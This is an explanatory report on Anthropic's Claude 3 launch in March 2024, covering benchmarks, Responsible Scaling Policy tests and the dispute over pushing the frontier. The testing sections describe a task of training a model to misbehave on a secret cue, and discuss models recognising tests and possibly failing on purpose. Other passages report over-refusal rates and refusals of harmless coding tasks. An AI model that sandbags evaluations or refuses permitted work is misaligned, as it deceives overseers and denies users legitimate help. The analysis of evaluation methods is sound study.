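# Anthropic in March 2024: the Claude 3 models and the case for third-party testing

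## What did Anthropic release in March 2024, and how good were the models?

In March 2024, the American company Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three large language models (AI systems that read and write text). The largest, Claude 3 Opus, and the middle one, Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on March 4, and the smallest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out on March 13. Anthropic said that Opus led the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability available at the time. This surprised people who had understood that the company would not try to push that frontier. On March 25, Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI companies' tests of their own models are not enough and that outsiders must test the most powerful systems.

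Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president. The founders thought that AI could become dangerous as it grew more capable and that much of the research on making it safe required advanced models, so they set out to build such models and do that research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its investors include Google and Amazon (Bowden, 2024, *Google and Amazon-Backed Anthropic Introduces Claude 3*), and it trained Claude 3 on hardware from both. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, ties the development and release of models to tests for catastrophic risk. The policy gives each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). In March 2024, ASL-2 meant early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet likely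 to cause a catastrophe, and ASL-3 would have required stronger safeguards.

The leading model before Claude 3 was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year, longer than any model since. By early 2024 competitors were close. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, listed Google's Gemini 1.5 (February 15), Mistral Large from the French company Mistral (February 26) and Opus among the new models in or near GPT-4's class. OpenAI had also released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 and updated it in January 2024. Much of the argument about how good Opus was is about which version of GPT-4 to compare it with.

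### The launch

Anthropic presented the three sizes as a choice between intelligence, speed and cost in its announcement, which is reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Sonnet powered the company's free chatbot. Opus was available to subscribers paying $20 a month, and developers could build either model into their own software.

All three models accept text and images but produce only text. They read and write text in units called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Their context window, the amount of text they can take into account at once, is 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. Anthropic said Opus could handle a million tokens for customers who asked. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document that accompanied the launch, gives August 2023 as the cutoff for the training data. The data included public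 web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, and data Anthropic generated itself, but nothing users had typed into earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic did not disclose the models' sizes.

Developers pay by the token, with one price for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. Per million tokens of input and output, Opus cost $15 and $75, Sonnet $3 and $15, and Haiku $0.25 and $1.25. A one-page summary of a long report might mean reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000, which would cost $0.225 with Opus, $0.045 with Sonnet, and $0.00375 with Haiku, a sixtieth of the price of Opus. Willison compared these prices with OpenAI's and found that Sonnet was cheaper than every version of GPT-4, and Haiku cheaper even than GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's budget model.

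Anthropic aimed Haiku at businesses that need to process a lot of text quickly, such as customer support desks and firms analyzing quarterly filings, contracts and legal cases. Anthropic said Haiku was three times faster than its peers for the vast majority of workloads and could read 21,000 tokens (about 30 pages) a second for prompts under 32,000 tokens. The company also said Haiku could process 400 US Supreme Court cases or 2,500 images for one dollar. A dollar buys four million input tokens, so the first figure implies cases of about 10,000 tokens each, excluding the cost of any output.

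Haiku scored well for such a cheap model. It got 75.2% on a general knowledge test, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It got 75.9% on a set of Python programming tasks, beating both the original GPT-4 (67.0%) and the larger Sonnet (73.0%). It got 33.3% on graduate-level science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Scores against the original GPT-4

Anthropic supported its claim about Opus mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Its argument relied mostly on four of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers Anthropic published.

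| Benchmark | What it measures | Opus | Sonnet | Haiku | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 86.8 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 50.4 | 40.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| MATH (no worked examples) | High-school competition problems | 60.1 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
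| HumanEval | Short Python programs, which a computer checks by running them | 84.9 | 73.0 | 75.9 | 67.0 |

Opus and GPT-4 scored about the same on MMLU, but Opus did clearly better on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark released in November 2023. Its questions are ones that experts in the field agreed on but experts from other fields got wrong, even with more than half an hour per question and full internet access. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored about 11 points above that, and Opus about 25 points above it. Specialists score between 60% and 80%. Because Opus's score varied a good deal between runs, Anthropic averaged ten runs, shuffling the order of the answers each time. When Anthropic had Opus answer every question 32 times and used the most common answer, the score rose to 59.5%.

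Some of the gaps depend on how the testers posed the questions. Scores can rise if a tester first shows the model a few worked examples (a "five-shot" prompt has five, a "zero-shot" prompt none) or asks it to reason step by step before answering. In the table's zero-shot MATH results, Opus leads GPT-4 by almost 18 points. With four worked examples, Opus scored 61% and GPT-4 52.9%, a lead of about eight points. Elsewhere the differences in method favored GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Opus got 95.0% with no examples, while GPT-4 got 92.0% with five examples and extra training.

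Opus and GPT-4 scored almost the same on several older tests. Opus led by a tenth of a point on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which test common-sense reasoning. Results on exams written for people were mixed. Opus did better on the multistate bar exam (85% against 75.7%) and on the writing part of the GRE, the test for admission to American graduate schools. GPT-4 did better on the GRE's verbal and quantitative parts and on the law school admission test (163 against 161).

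### The GPT-4 Turbo problem

These comparisons used older versions of GPT-4 and did not include GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was selling as its best model in March 2024. Most of the figures were for the first public version of GPT-4 and came from OpenAI's technical report of a year earlier. The GPQA figure came from that benchmark's creators, who had used a version from June 2023.

Anthropic acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that engineers had worked on prompts and examples and "reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4T model." The scores were in Promptbase, Microsoft's public collection of prompts and results. MSPoweruser's *Is Claude 3 really better than GPT-4?* (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test where a direct comparison was possible. On HumanEval, for example, Opus led the original GPT-4 by 18 points but trailed GPT-4 Turbo by about three. The article credits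 the commentator Tolga Bilge with noticing that Anthropic's GPT-4 figures were old.

That comparison also has a weakness, because engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had tuned their prompts to get the most out of GPT-4 Turbo. Opus might have gained from the same tuning. Still, the result removes most of the evidence that Opus led the field on standard benchmarks. The remaining evidence is GPQA, which nobody had yet run on GPT-4 Turbo. Opus beat the older GPT-4 by almost 15 points on that test, so it was plausible that Opus was ahead of GPT-4 Turbo too, but at the launch this was a guess.

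### What outsiders found

Independent tests in the first days put Opus and GPT-4 Turbo close together. Lech Mazur built one from 267 Connections puzzles, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups with a hidden link. Mazur posed each puzzle with three different prompts, allowed one attempt and gave partial credit. Anthropic could hardly have prepared for this test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. The other models were far behind, with Mistral Large at 17.7, Google's Gemini Pro at 14.2 and Sonnet at 7.6.

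On programming, the order was reversed. Aider (2024), an open-source project that makes a tool for writing code with a language model, gave the models 133 Python exercises, with a second try after seeing the error messages if they failed. Opus completed 68.4%, the highest score recorded on the test until then and a few points above GPT-4 Turbo. On first tries alone, the two were about equal, at roughly 54%. With 133 exercises, the margin of error is around eight points either way, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that Opus was better. Aider also noted that OpenAI's models were almost as good, faster and cheaper, and that Claude refused some harmless coding tasks.

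Users' reports were more favorable than the benchmark scores. Several programmers who moved their daily work to Opus said it solved problems GPT-4 could not. One experienced evaluator wrote at the launch that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After a day of use, the evaluator still held that view but thought Opus advanced it "at least a little," especially in coding and mathematical reasoning, which was odd given the benchmark scores. Others complained that Opus confidently invented the contents of research papers. Willison wrote on March 8 that "the vibes on this one are really strong." *Claude 3*, a launch-week review in the newsletter Understanding AI, gave Claude the same challenges on which Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had earlier lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo. It found that Claude did better than Gemini had and matched GPT-4, but had no major new abilities.

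Impressions like these are hard to combine. The research organization LMSYS tried to do so with a website called the Chatbot Arena, where a visitor typed a question, two anonymous models answered, and the visitor voted for the better answer. LMSYS turned the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between the two is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

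In early March voters preferred Opus to the first versions of GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo. By the March 26 update, Opus had moved to the top. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists Opus at 1253, the November version of GPT-4 Turbo at 1251, and the January version at 1248. By the rating formula, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the votes, and LMSYS ranked all three models joint first, though news reports emphasized GPT-4's fall to second place, its first since launch. Opus's lead over the original GPT-4, at 1185, was larger and means winning about 60% of the votes. Haiku, at 1179, nearly matched the original GPT-4 at a small fraction of the price of Opus.

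By April 12, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo had taken first place back from Opus, although Opus still led on questions longer than 500 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). Opus did worse with images. In June, LMSYS (2024) opened a separate ranking for questions about pictures, where Opus had 1084 points to GPT-4 Turbo's 1167, which corresponds to losing about 62% of the votes between the two.

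### Later measurements

Two research groups have since put Opus and the GPT-4 models on a common scale, which nobody had done properly in March 2024.

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for general capability. In its data of September 1, 2026, Opus scores 126.5, the original GPT-4 126.2 and the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo 126.0. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out five weeks after Opus, scores 127.6. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty, as the 90% interval for Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9. By Epoch's central estimates, Opus ended GPT-4's year-long lead, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, but by a very small margin. The frontier was rising by about six points a year in that period, so Opus's half-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo equals about a month of progress.

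The smaller models look less impressive on this scale than they did at launch. Sonnet scores 119.8 and Haiku 117.5, while Claude 2, Anthropic's best model of July 2023, scores 119.5. These intervals overlap too, and the scores don't suggest that Sonnet was a big step up in general capability. Sonnet looked stronger in the Arena, perhaps partly because votes there also reward tone, layout and a willingness to answer.

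METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's "time horizon." *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's first estimates as 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 6.4 for Opus and 8.5 for the November GPT-4 Turbo. METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revised estimates for GPT-4, the November GPT-4 Turbo and Opus are all about four minutes, so the original ranking was probably never very informative.

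Opus seems to have drawn level with GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024. If it was ahead overall, the lead was too small for voters or later measurements to detect reliably. It may have been better at hard science questions, long prompts and some kinds of programming, while GPT-4 Turbo was better with images and cheaper to use. Anthropic's claim to lead the frontier was defensible in comparison with the original GPT-4, but too strong as a claim about every model on the market. Still, Claude 2 had been clearly behind OpenAI's models, so catching up was a considerable change for Anthropic.

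Anthropic surpassed Opus on June 20, 2024, with the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0 on Epoch's index. The highest score in the September 2026 data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best models now get nearly full marks on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH and HumanEval, so these tests are no longer useful for comparing them.

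## What did Anthropic test before release, and what could the tests show?

Anthropic tested Opus for useful abilities and, because the RSP required it, for dangerous ones. In the first version of that policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. A model belongs at ASL-3 if its misuse makes such a catastrophe substantially more likely than it is with search engines and textbooks alone, or if the model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to that level before the stronger safeguards were ready.

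Anthropic meant the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It committed to running them whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning thresholds low enough that effective compute could grow sixfold between when a model crossed one and when it became dangerous. Anthropic had tried similar tests on Claude 2 or a model much like it, but it called the Claude 3 round the first full test of the process.

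Anthropic looked for three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act and spread without human control. A model that refuses a question scores the same as one that can't answer it, so the testers used a version of Opus with fewer refusals. They ran several rounds of tests, some on versions from earlier in training and some on a version very close to the released model. They found "no indicators of catastrophic risk," and Anthropic graded all three models ASL-2. It graded Sonnet and Haiku on the assumption that they were no more dangerous than the larger Opus.

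### The thresholds and the results

Anthropic tested autonomy with five tasks that it thought would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's service for developers, and another was to train a second language model to misbehave on a secret cue. Opus passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The warning line was passing at least half the tasks, or three of the five.

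Opus failed at least three of the tasks. It passed an easier version of the counterfeit-service task that didn't require registering a lookalike web address or running the service there. On the training task, it set up the second model and trained a smaller one on data it had made itself, but it couldn't fix the errors in training the full-size model on several chips. Anthropic attributed most of the failures to a lack of persistence, made-up facts, poor debugging and simple mistakes.

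Opus could cross the line in biology in two ways. The first was through a trial in which non-experts answered advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. Opus would cross the line if people using it were over 25% more accurate than people using only Google. People using Opus without safeguards were slightly more accurate than the Google group and took less time, while people using it with safeguards did no better on either measure. Opus would also cross the line if it scored 25% higher than Claude 2.1, Anthropic's previous model, on either of two sets of questions. It beat Claude 2.1 on one new multiple-choice test, but by less than 25%.

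What Anthropic published at launch makes these results hard to interpret. The model card doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the gain. It also doesn't make clear whether a 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. If the Google group got 40% right, the threshold could be 50% or 65%. Another weakness is that the comparison with Claude 2.1 measures only the change from one model to the next. If each new model scored 20% higher than the last, none would cross the threshold, but after four models the score would have doubled. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank critique of scaling policies, recommends stating thresholds as an absolute level of risk instead, such as a 0.01% chance of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe.

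The cyber tests covered six classes of expert work, in which the model had to find a serious weakness in software or write a program to exploit one. To reach the threshold, Opus had to succeed at least 20% of the time in at least two classes, and security experts reading the transcripts had to judge that it showed a researcher's intuition. Opus scored 30% on one task, but the experts were not worried because it had needed substantial hints and the task started at the last step of a longer attack. Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tests without hints, though with detailed hints it often wrote a program that needed only a few corrections to work.

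### How much does a failed test prove?

Anthropic set the standard at one success in ten attempts because a model that manages a task 10% of the time can probably be improved until it succeeds much more often. But ten attempts are too few to identify such a model reliably. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten.

Using five tasks doesn't solve the problem. A model with a true success rate of 10% on every task ought to cross the warning line by passing three or more tasks. If its attempts are independent, it will do so only about 77% of the time. Anthropic also gave Opus fewer than ten attempts at some tasks. With five attempts at each task, the same model would cross the line only about a third of the time.

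Still, bad luck probably doesn't explain Opus's failures. Anthropic cut the attempts short mainly when Opus kept failing to make meaningful progress, and a model that makes little progress is less likely to succeed on the next try than one that nearly finishes. Some of the tasks were also strictly easier than the ones in the policy, so a model that failed them would have failed the originals too. METR later estimated that Opus succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about four minutes, so it is unlikely that Opus was close to mastering tasks that take experts hours.

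The bigger uncertainty is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design and on two of four standard sets of biology and medical questions. Because Opus was much stronger in most other ways, Anthropic suspected that the tests had not brought out its full ability. The company also thought that better prompting and further training might fix some of the failures in the cyber tests. Running more attempts would not resolve this uncertainty, because repeating a poor prompt only measures how well the model does with that prompt.

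Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its results "do not comprehensively rule out risk." It relied on the margin built into the thresholds to cover abilities the testers had missed.

### What Anthropic said later

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) went further, saying that it was impossible to guarantee that testing brings out all of a model's relevant abilities. One difficulty is that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. In comments accompanying the report on the Opus tests, Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, had said that the tests might not have brought out all of the model's abilities. Anthropic shared the comments with its board and summarized them for the US Department of Commerce. *Reflections*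 also said that human trials need good expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics to give a meaningful result.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of shortcomings when it revised the policy in October. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that the company's first review of its own compliance had found a small number of cases where it had not met the policy's full requirements. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic said that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

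Anthropic did not say which model's tests had this problem, so it may not have affected Opus. The omission is surprising either way, because Anthropic had used step-by-step reasoning and repeated sampling to raise the benchmark scores it published for Opus. Anthropic also finished a round of tests three days late and changed the autonomy tasks, but these lapses concerned its "most recent" tests, so they probably came after the Claude 3 round.

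The review also weakens the argument from margins. In one area, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer, and the company said its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so the margin that was supposed to make up for weak elicitation was partly a guess. The ASL-2 grade was probably right for Opus, given how badly it did without help, but the tests could not show how far it was from ASL-3.

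Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In May, it had defended fixing thresholds in advance, even somewhat arbitrary ones, because they make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to relax its standards. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic objected that the October version no longer specified tests in advance and left employees to design and run them. Better tests may well require that freedom, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

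### The pizza sentence

The most widely discussed result came from a test of the model's memory rather than its dangers. In a "needle in a haystack" test, the tester hides a sentence in a long collection of documents and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. Anthropic used 30 sentences and up to 200,000 tokens of essays, encyclopedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Opus found the right sentence 99.4% of the time on average.

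One of the hidden sentences said that the best pizza topping combination was figs, prosciutto and goat cheese. Opus quoted it correctly, then wrote that it didn't fit with the other documents, which were about programming, startups and finding work you love, and that someone might have put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention."

The remark shows much less than the self-awareness some people saw in it, since a careful reader would notice a sentence about pizza among essays on startups. Opus had already given the right answer, so noticing didn't change the result. Anthropic drew the more modest conclusion that such artificial tests could become less useful as models improved.

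The remark matters because safety tests rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. A model that can recognize a test could behave better during it, or hide an ability by failing on purpose. The 2023 version of the RSP already mentioned this problem, but only for a future ASL-4, where testers would have to consider whether a model could systematically undermine its own evaluation. There is no sign that Opus did this in the RSP tests.

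### Refusals and everyday safety

Anthropic also tested how often the models refuse harmless requests, which earlier versions of Claude had a reputation for doing. XSTest measures this with about 200 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of them and Opus refused 9%.

Only Opus improved on this test. In figures Anthropic published in June 2024, Sonnet wrongly refused 36.6% of the prompts and Haiku 33.1%, about the same as Claude 2.1. Opus was much better at recognizing harmless prompts with alarming wording, but it refused harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, more often than the other two. It wrongly refused 11.9% of them, compared with 8.8% for Sonnet and 6.6% for Haiku. Opus also refused 92% of the toxic WildChat requests.

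Anthropic's staff tested the models with images in conversations about subjects such as fraud, violent extremism and dangerous weapons. Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts and Sonnet to 375. Some of the harmless responses were poor because the models misdescribed a picture or failed to recognize that it was harmful. Such results help in judging a product, but they provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, which depends on what a model can do once someone has got past its refusals.

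### Who outside Anthropic tested Claude 3?

Anthropic had outside help with its testing. Expert consultants agreed that Opus had not crossed the biology thresholds, and external testers tried to make the models break the company's rules on more than a dozen subjects. Paid raters and specialists in fields such as law and medicine compared Sonnet's answers with those of older models. But Anthropic ran these tests and decided what to publish about them.

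There is no public evidence that an independent organization tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities before its release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 survey of the leading companies, describes Anthropic's outside evaluations before deployment as "currently nothing." METR had tested Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should call this work an audit. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release.

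The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023 to test advanced models, apparently had no early access to Claude 3 either. Politico reported this in April 2024, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The newsletter quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Later statements are consistent with the report. When Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute before today's launch* (Hersey, 2024) called it a rare move. In August, Clark mentioned only that model when describing the year's work with the institute, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

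It is less clear whether Anthropic broke a promise. At a summit in November 2023, the UK government (2023) announced that countries and AI companies had agreed on a plan for testing models before and after deployment, with governments involved. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a landmark agreement. One commenter on the newsletter doubted that the companies had committed to anything specific. Another thought they had probably made an informal agreement and broken its spirit, since none of them denied the commitment when asked. Nobody has produced a text that obliged Anthropic to give the institute access to Claude 3.

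Outside testing faced practical obstacles. In the comments on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who appeared to have worked on METR's earlier tests recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep a model running for the testers, and that both organizations kept changing their contacts. Another commenter said an employee of a leading AI company had told them that outside evaluators were very slow and that the companies were "far better at eliciting capabilities" from their own models.

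That is a reasonable argument for companies to test their own models, but it doesn't always hold. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives a later example involving an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic got the model to score 21% on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had already got it to score 51%.

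## Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

Many people in AI safety believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, and the main complaint about Claude 3 in March 2024 concerned this alleged promise rather than the models' safety tests. People argued about whether Anthropic had made such a commitment and whether Claude 3 broke it, and often confused the two questions.

The point of such a promise would be to avoid speeding up a race. If a safety-minded company releases the best model available, its competitors have a reason to hurry and may spend less time on safety. A company that only matches what others have released puts less pressure on them and still has strong models for its own research.

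### What Anthropic had said

In early 2022, Dario Amodei said on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or try to build much bigger models than other organizations. He was describing an attitude rather than a policy, and he wanted Anthropic to do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art."

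The most detailed account comes from a private conversation in late October 2022 between Amodei and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best models," letting another company move first and then catching up. Gwern wrote this down in March 2024, 17 months later, without quoting Amodei.

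In its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety," Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had used it for research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to offer Claude to the public only after the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. This delay is the best evidence that Anthropic acted on its concern about speeding up deployment, at some commercial cost. But the essay explains a decision about one model and sets no rule for later ones.

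But in a leaked pitch to investors from the same spring, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." That August, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration in AI but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once others had caused it.

The RSP, which followed in September 2023, sets no limit based on what competitors have released. When Anthropic judges a model's risk under the policy, it has to ignore other companies' models, so that a competitor's dangerous release can't excuse a dangerous release by Anthropic. By the same logic, Anthropic may release a safe model however far it is ahead of competitors' models.

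The report that caused the most trouble came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Around the time of the Claude 3 launch, people learned that Moskovitz had come away from a private conversation with Amodei believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The date of the conversation is unclear, and Moskovitz's post about it is no longer online. In late 2025, Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic who runs an AI governance nonprofit, reported that another early investor, the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, had formed the same impression.

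Anthropic never publicly ruled out leading the frontier, but people who had talked with Amodei privately believed he had ruled out a large lead. The launch announcement showed none of the earlier reluctance. In it, Anthropic wrote of pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities," said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes, and promised frequent updates.

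### Was it a commitment?

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, said that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined in 2023 and never got the impression that it would not advance the state of the art. He remembered a vaguer plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He said that the Responsible Scaling Policy had since made the strategy more definite, and that Anthropic would now build and release models only within the policy's limits. He later called the belief that Anthropic had made a promise an honest miscommunication that had grown as people passed it on.

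Other people remembered it differently. One had heard people at or close to Anthropic say that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. A critic said some Anthropic employees agreed that the company had implied this. Another said an employee had confirmed the idea was widespread in 2022, but Hubinger replied that this misdescribed general thoughts about strategy.

The critics also said that if the RSP had replaced an older intention to stay behind the frontier, Anthropic should have explained that when it published the policy. One critic had read the RSP as a plan for scaling safely while staying at or behind the frontier, and nothing in the text contradicts that reading. In this critic's view, Anthropic had used a vague assurance to attract staff and money and then treated it as non-binding because it was vague.

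One commenter thought the belief had been unreasonable from the start, because a company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of investment was very unlikely to keep such a promise for long. Someone replied that Anthropic was founded before ChatGPT, when much less money was at stake and the promise was easier to believe.

### Did Claude 3 break it?

Whether Anthropic kept the commitment with Claude 3 depends on which version one uses. Moskovitz's version includes the word "meaningfully," and Opus led GPT-4 Turbo by too little for later measurements to detect reliably, so Anthropic probably kept the promise by that standard. Gwern's version is stricter. Opus was hardly second-best, since it at least matched the best model on sale, but Gwern's version allowed Anthropic to catch up with a competitor that had moved first, as it did with Opus.

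Several people argued in March 2024 that matching GPT-4 a year later was compatible with staying behind the frontier, especially since OpenAI was sure to have something better on the way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that Opus did advance the frontier but didn't flagrantly violate the supposed policy, though an ideal Anthropic would have held back a little more. He criticized the company's communication more harshly, because he had no doubt that it had worked hard to give a false impression, even if it had kept to its exact words.

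The defense is awkward for Anthropic. One critic argued that either Opus was not ahead of its competitors and Anthropic's advertising was misleading, or Opus was ahead and Anthropic had misled the people who thought it wouldn't try to be.

Some people on the forum discounted the advertising, since companies routinely exaggerate and copywriters may not speak for the leadership. Others answered that nobody can hold a company to its word if its public statements don't count as evidence. Launch claims are poor evidence of how good a model is, but better evidence of intent. If Anthropic had felt bound not to lead, it would have had reason to describe Opus as catching up, but it described Opus as leading. The claim also matters because competitors respond to how far ahead they think a model is. One commenter guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next generation forward by about three months,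 but nobody has shown that it did.

### Did Anthropic deceive anyone?

The investor pitch is the main evidence for deception. If Amodei told investors that Anthropic hoped for a lead nobody could close, and told Moskovitz that it would avoid any meaningful lead, he seems to have misled one of them.

Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. Gwern imagined two leading companies, each holding improvements in reserve. If a newcomer spent $10 billion to catch up, either leader could cut its prices or release its next model and bankrupt the newcomer, so nobody who knew this would try. Critics doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. A commenter replied that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to think of their money as something like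 a donation.

Gwern's argument shows that both statements could have been sincere, but only if the commitment covered releases and not research. Gwern's reading of the pitch is also strained, because "anyone" would normally include OpenAI.

There are more innocent explanations than lying. Anthropic's leaders may have known about the misunderstanding and left it alone because it helped them, or they may not have known how many people shared it. Amodei may also have meant what he said in 2022 and later changed his mind. One commenter suggested that such a change happened around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would fit both Gwern's conversation a month earlier and the investor pitch the following spring.

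Gwern and Moskovitz had both spoken to Amodei himself, so the belief that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier didn't come only from rumor. But a listener can mistake a description of current plans for a promise, and without Amodei's actual words we can't tell whether he intended that. After the launch, Anthropic must have known about the belief, because its employees took part in the dispute and participants asked the company to state its intentions. Critics were still asking for a public explanation in late 2025. By then Anthropic was at least leaving a known misunderstanding uncorrected.

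### Did the release do harm?

Even if Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Claude 3, the release may not have made the world more dangerous. In a poll on LessWrong, readers suggested statements about Anthropic and others publicly marked whether they agreed. Many disagreed with the statement that deploying Claude 3 had increased AI risk.

One participant took this to mean that most people thought the release was reasonable, but withdrew the claim after an objection from someone who had voted that way and still thought the release unreasonable because of Anthropic's past commitments. The poll was meant to find topics for debate, and anyone on the forum could vote, so the result is also weak evidence about what AI safety researchers in general thought. Another statement in the poll was that Anthropic staff had told many recruits and funders that the company was committed to not advancing the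 frontier with a product launch. Someone pointed out that this statement left out the word "meaningfully."

Even one of Anthropic's harshest critics thought deploying Claude 3 was not very dangerous, but only because Opus's lead was smaller than the published scores suggested.

Some people argued that the release might slow AI down by weakening OpenAI. A company with the only top model can charge high prices, so investors will pay a lot for a share of its future profits. If several companies have similar models, competition reduces their expected profits, and investors should put in less. One commenter suggested that investors might give OpenAI and Anthropic a third of what they would have given OpenAI alone.

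For this to slow AI down, total investment has to fall, not just OpenAI's share of it. Later events give little support to the idea that it did. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. There is no sign that competition put investors off, though investment might have grown even faster without a strong competitor to OpenAI. A more modest argument is that Anthropic's money would otherwise have gone to startups that cared less about safety, or to Google's own AI work. That could be true even if total investment grew.

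### From the frontier to the RSP

The closest thing to an official answer is second-hand. In June 2024, a LessWrong commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If the report is accurate, Anthropic itself rejected the defense that Opus was too small an advance to count as pushing the frontier.

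Another critic later described a conversation with several employees, some of whom said that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, but might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. This probably best explains the conflicting accounts. Anthropic seems to have had a real preference for not leading, which some people took as a promise, and to have dropped that preference without telling them.

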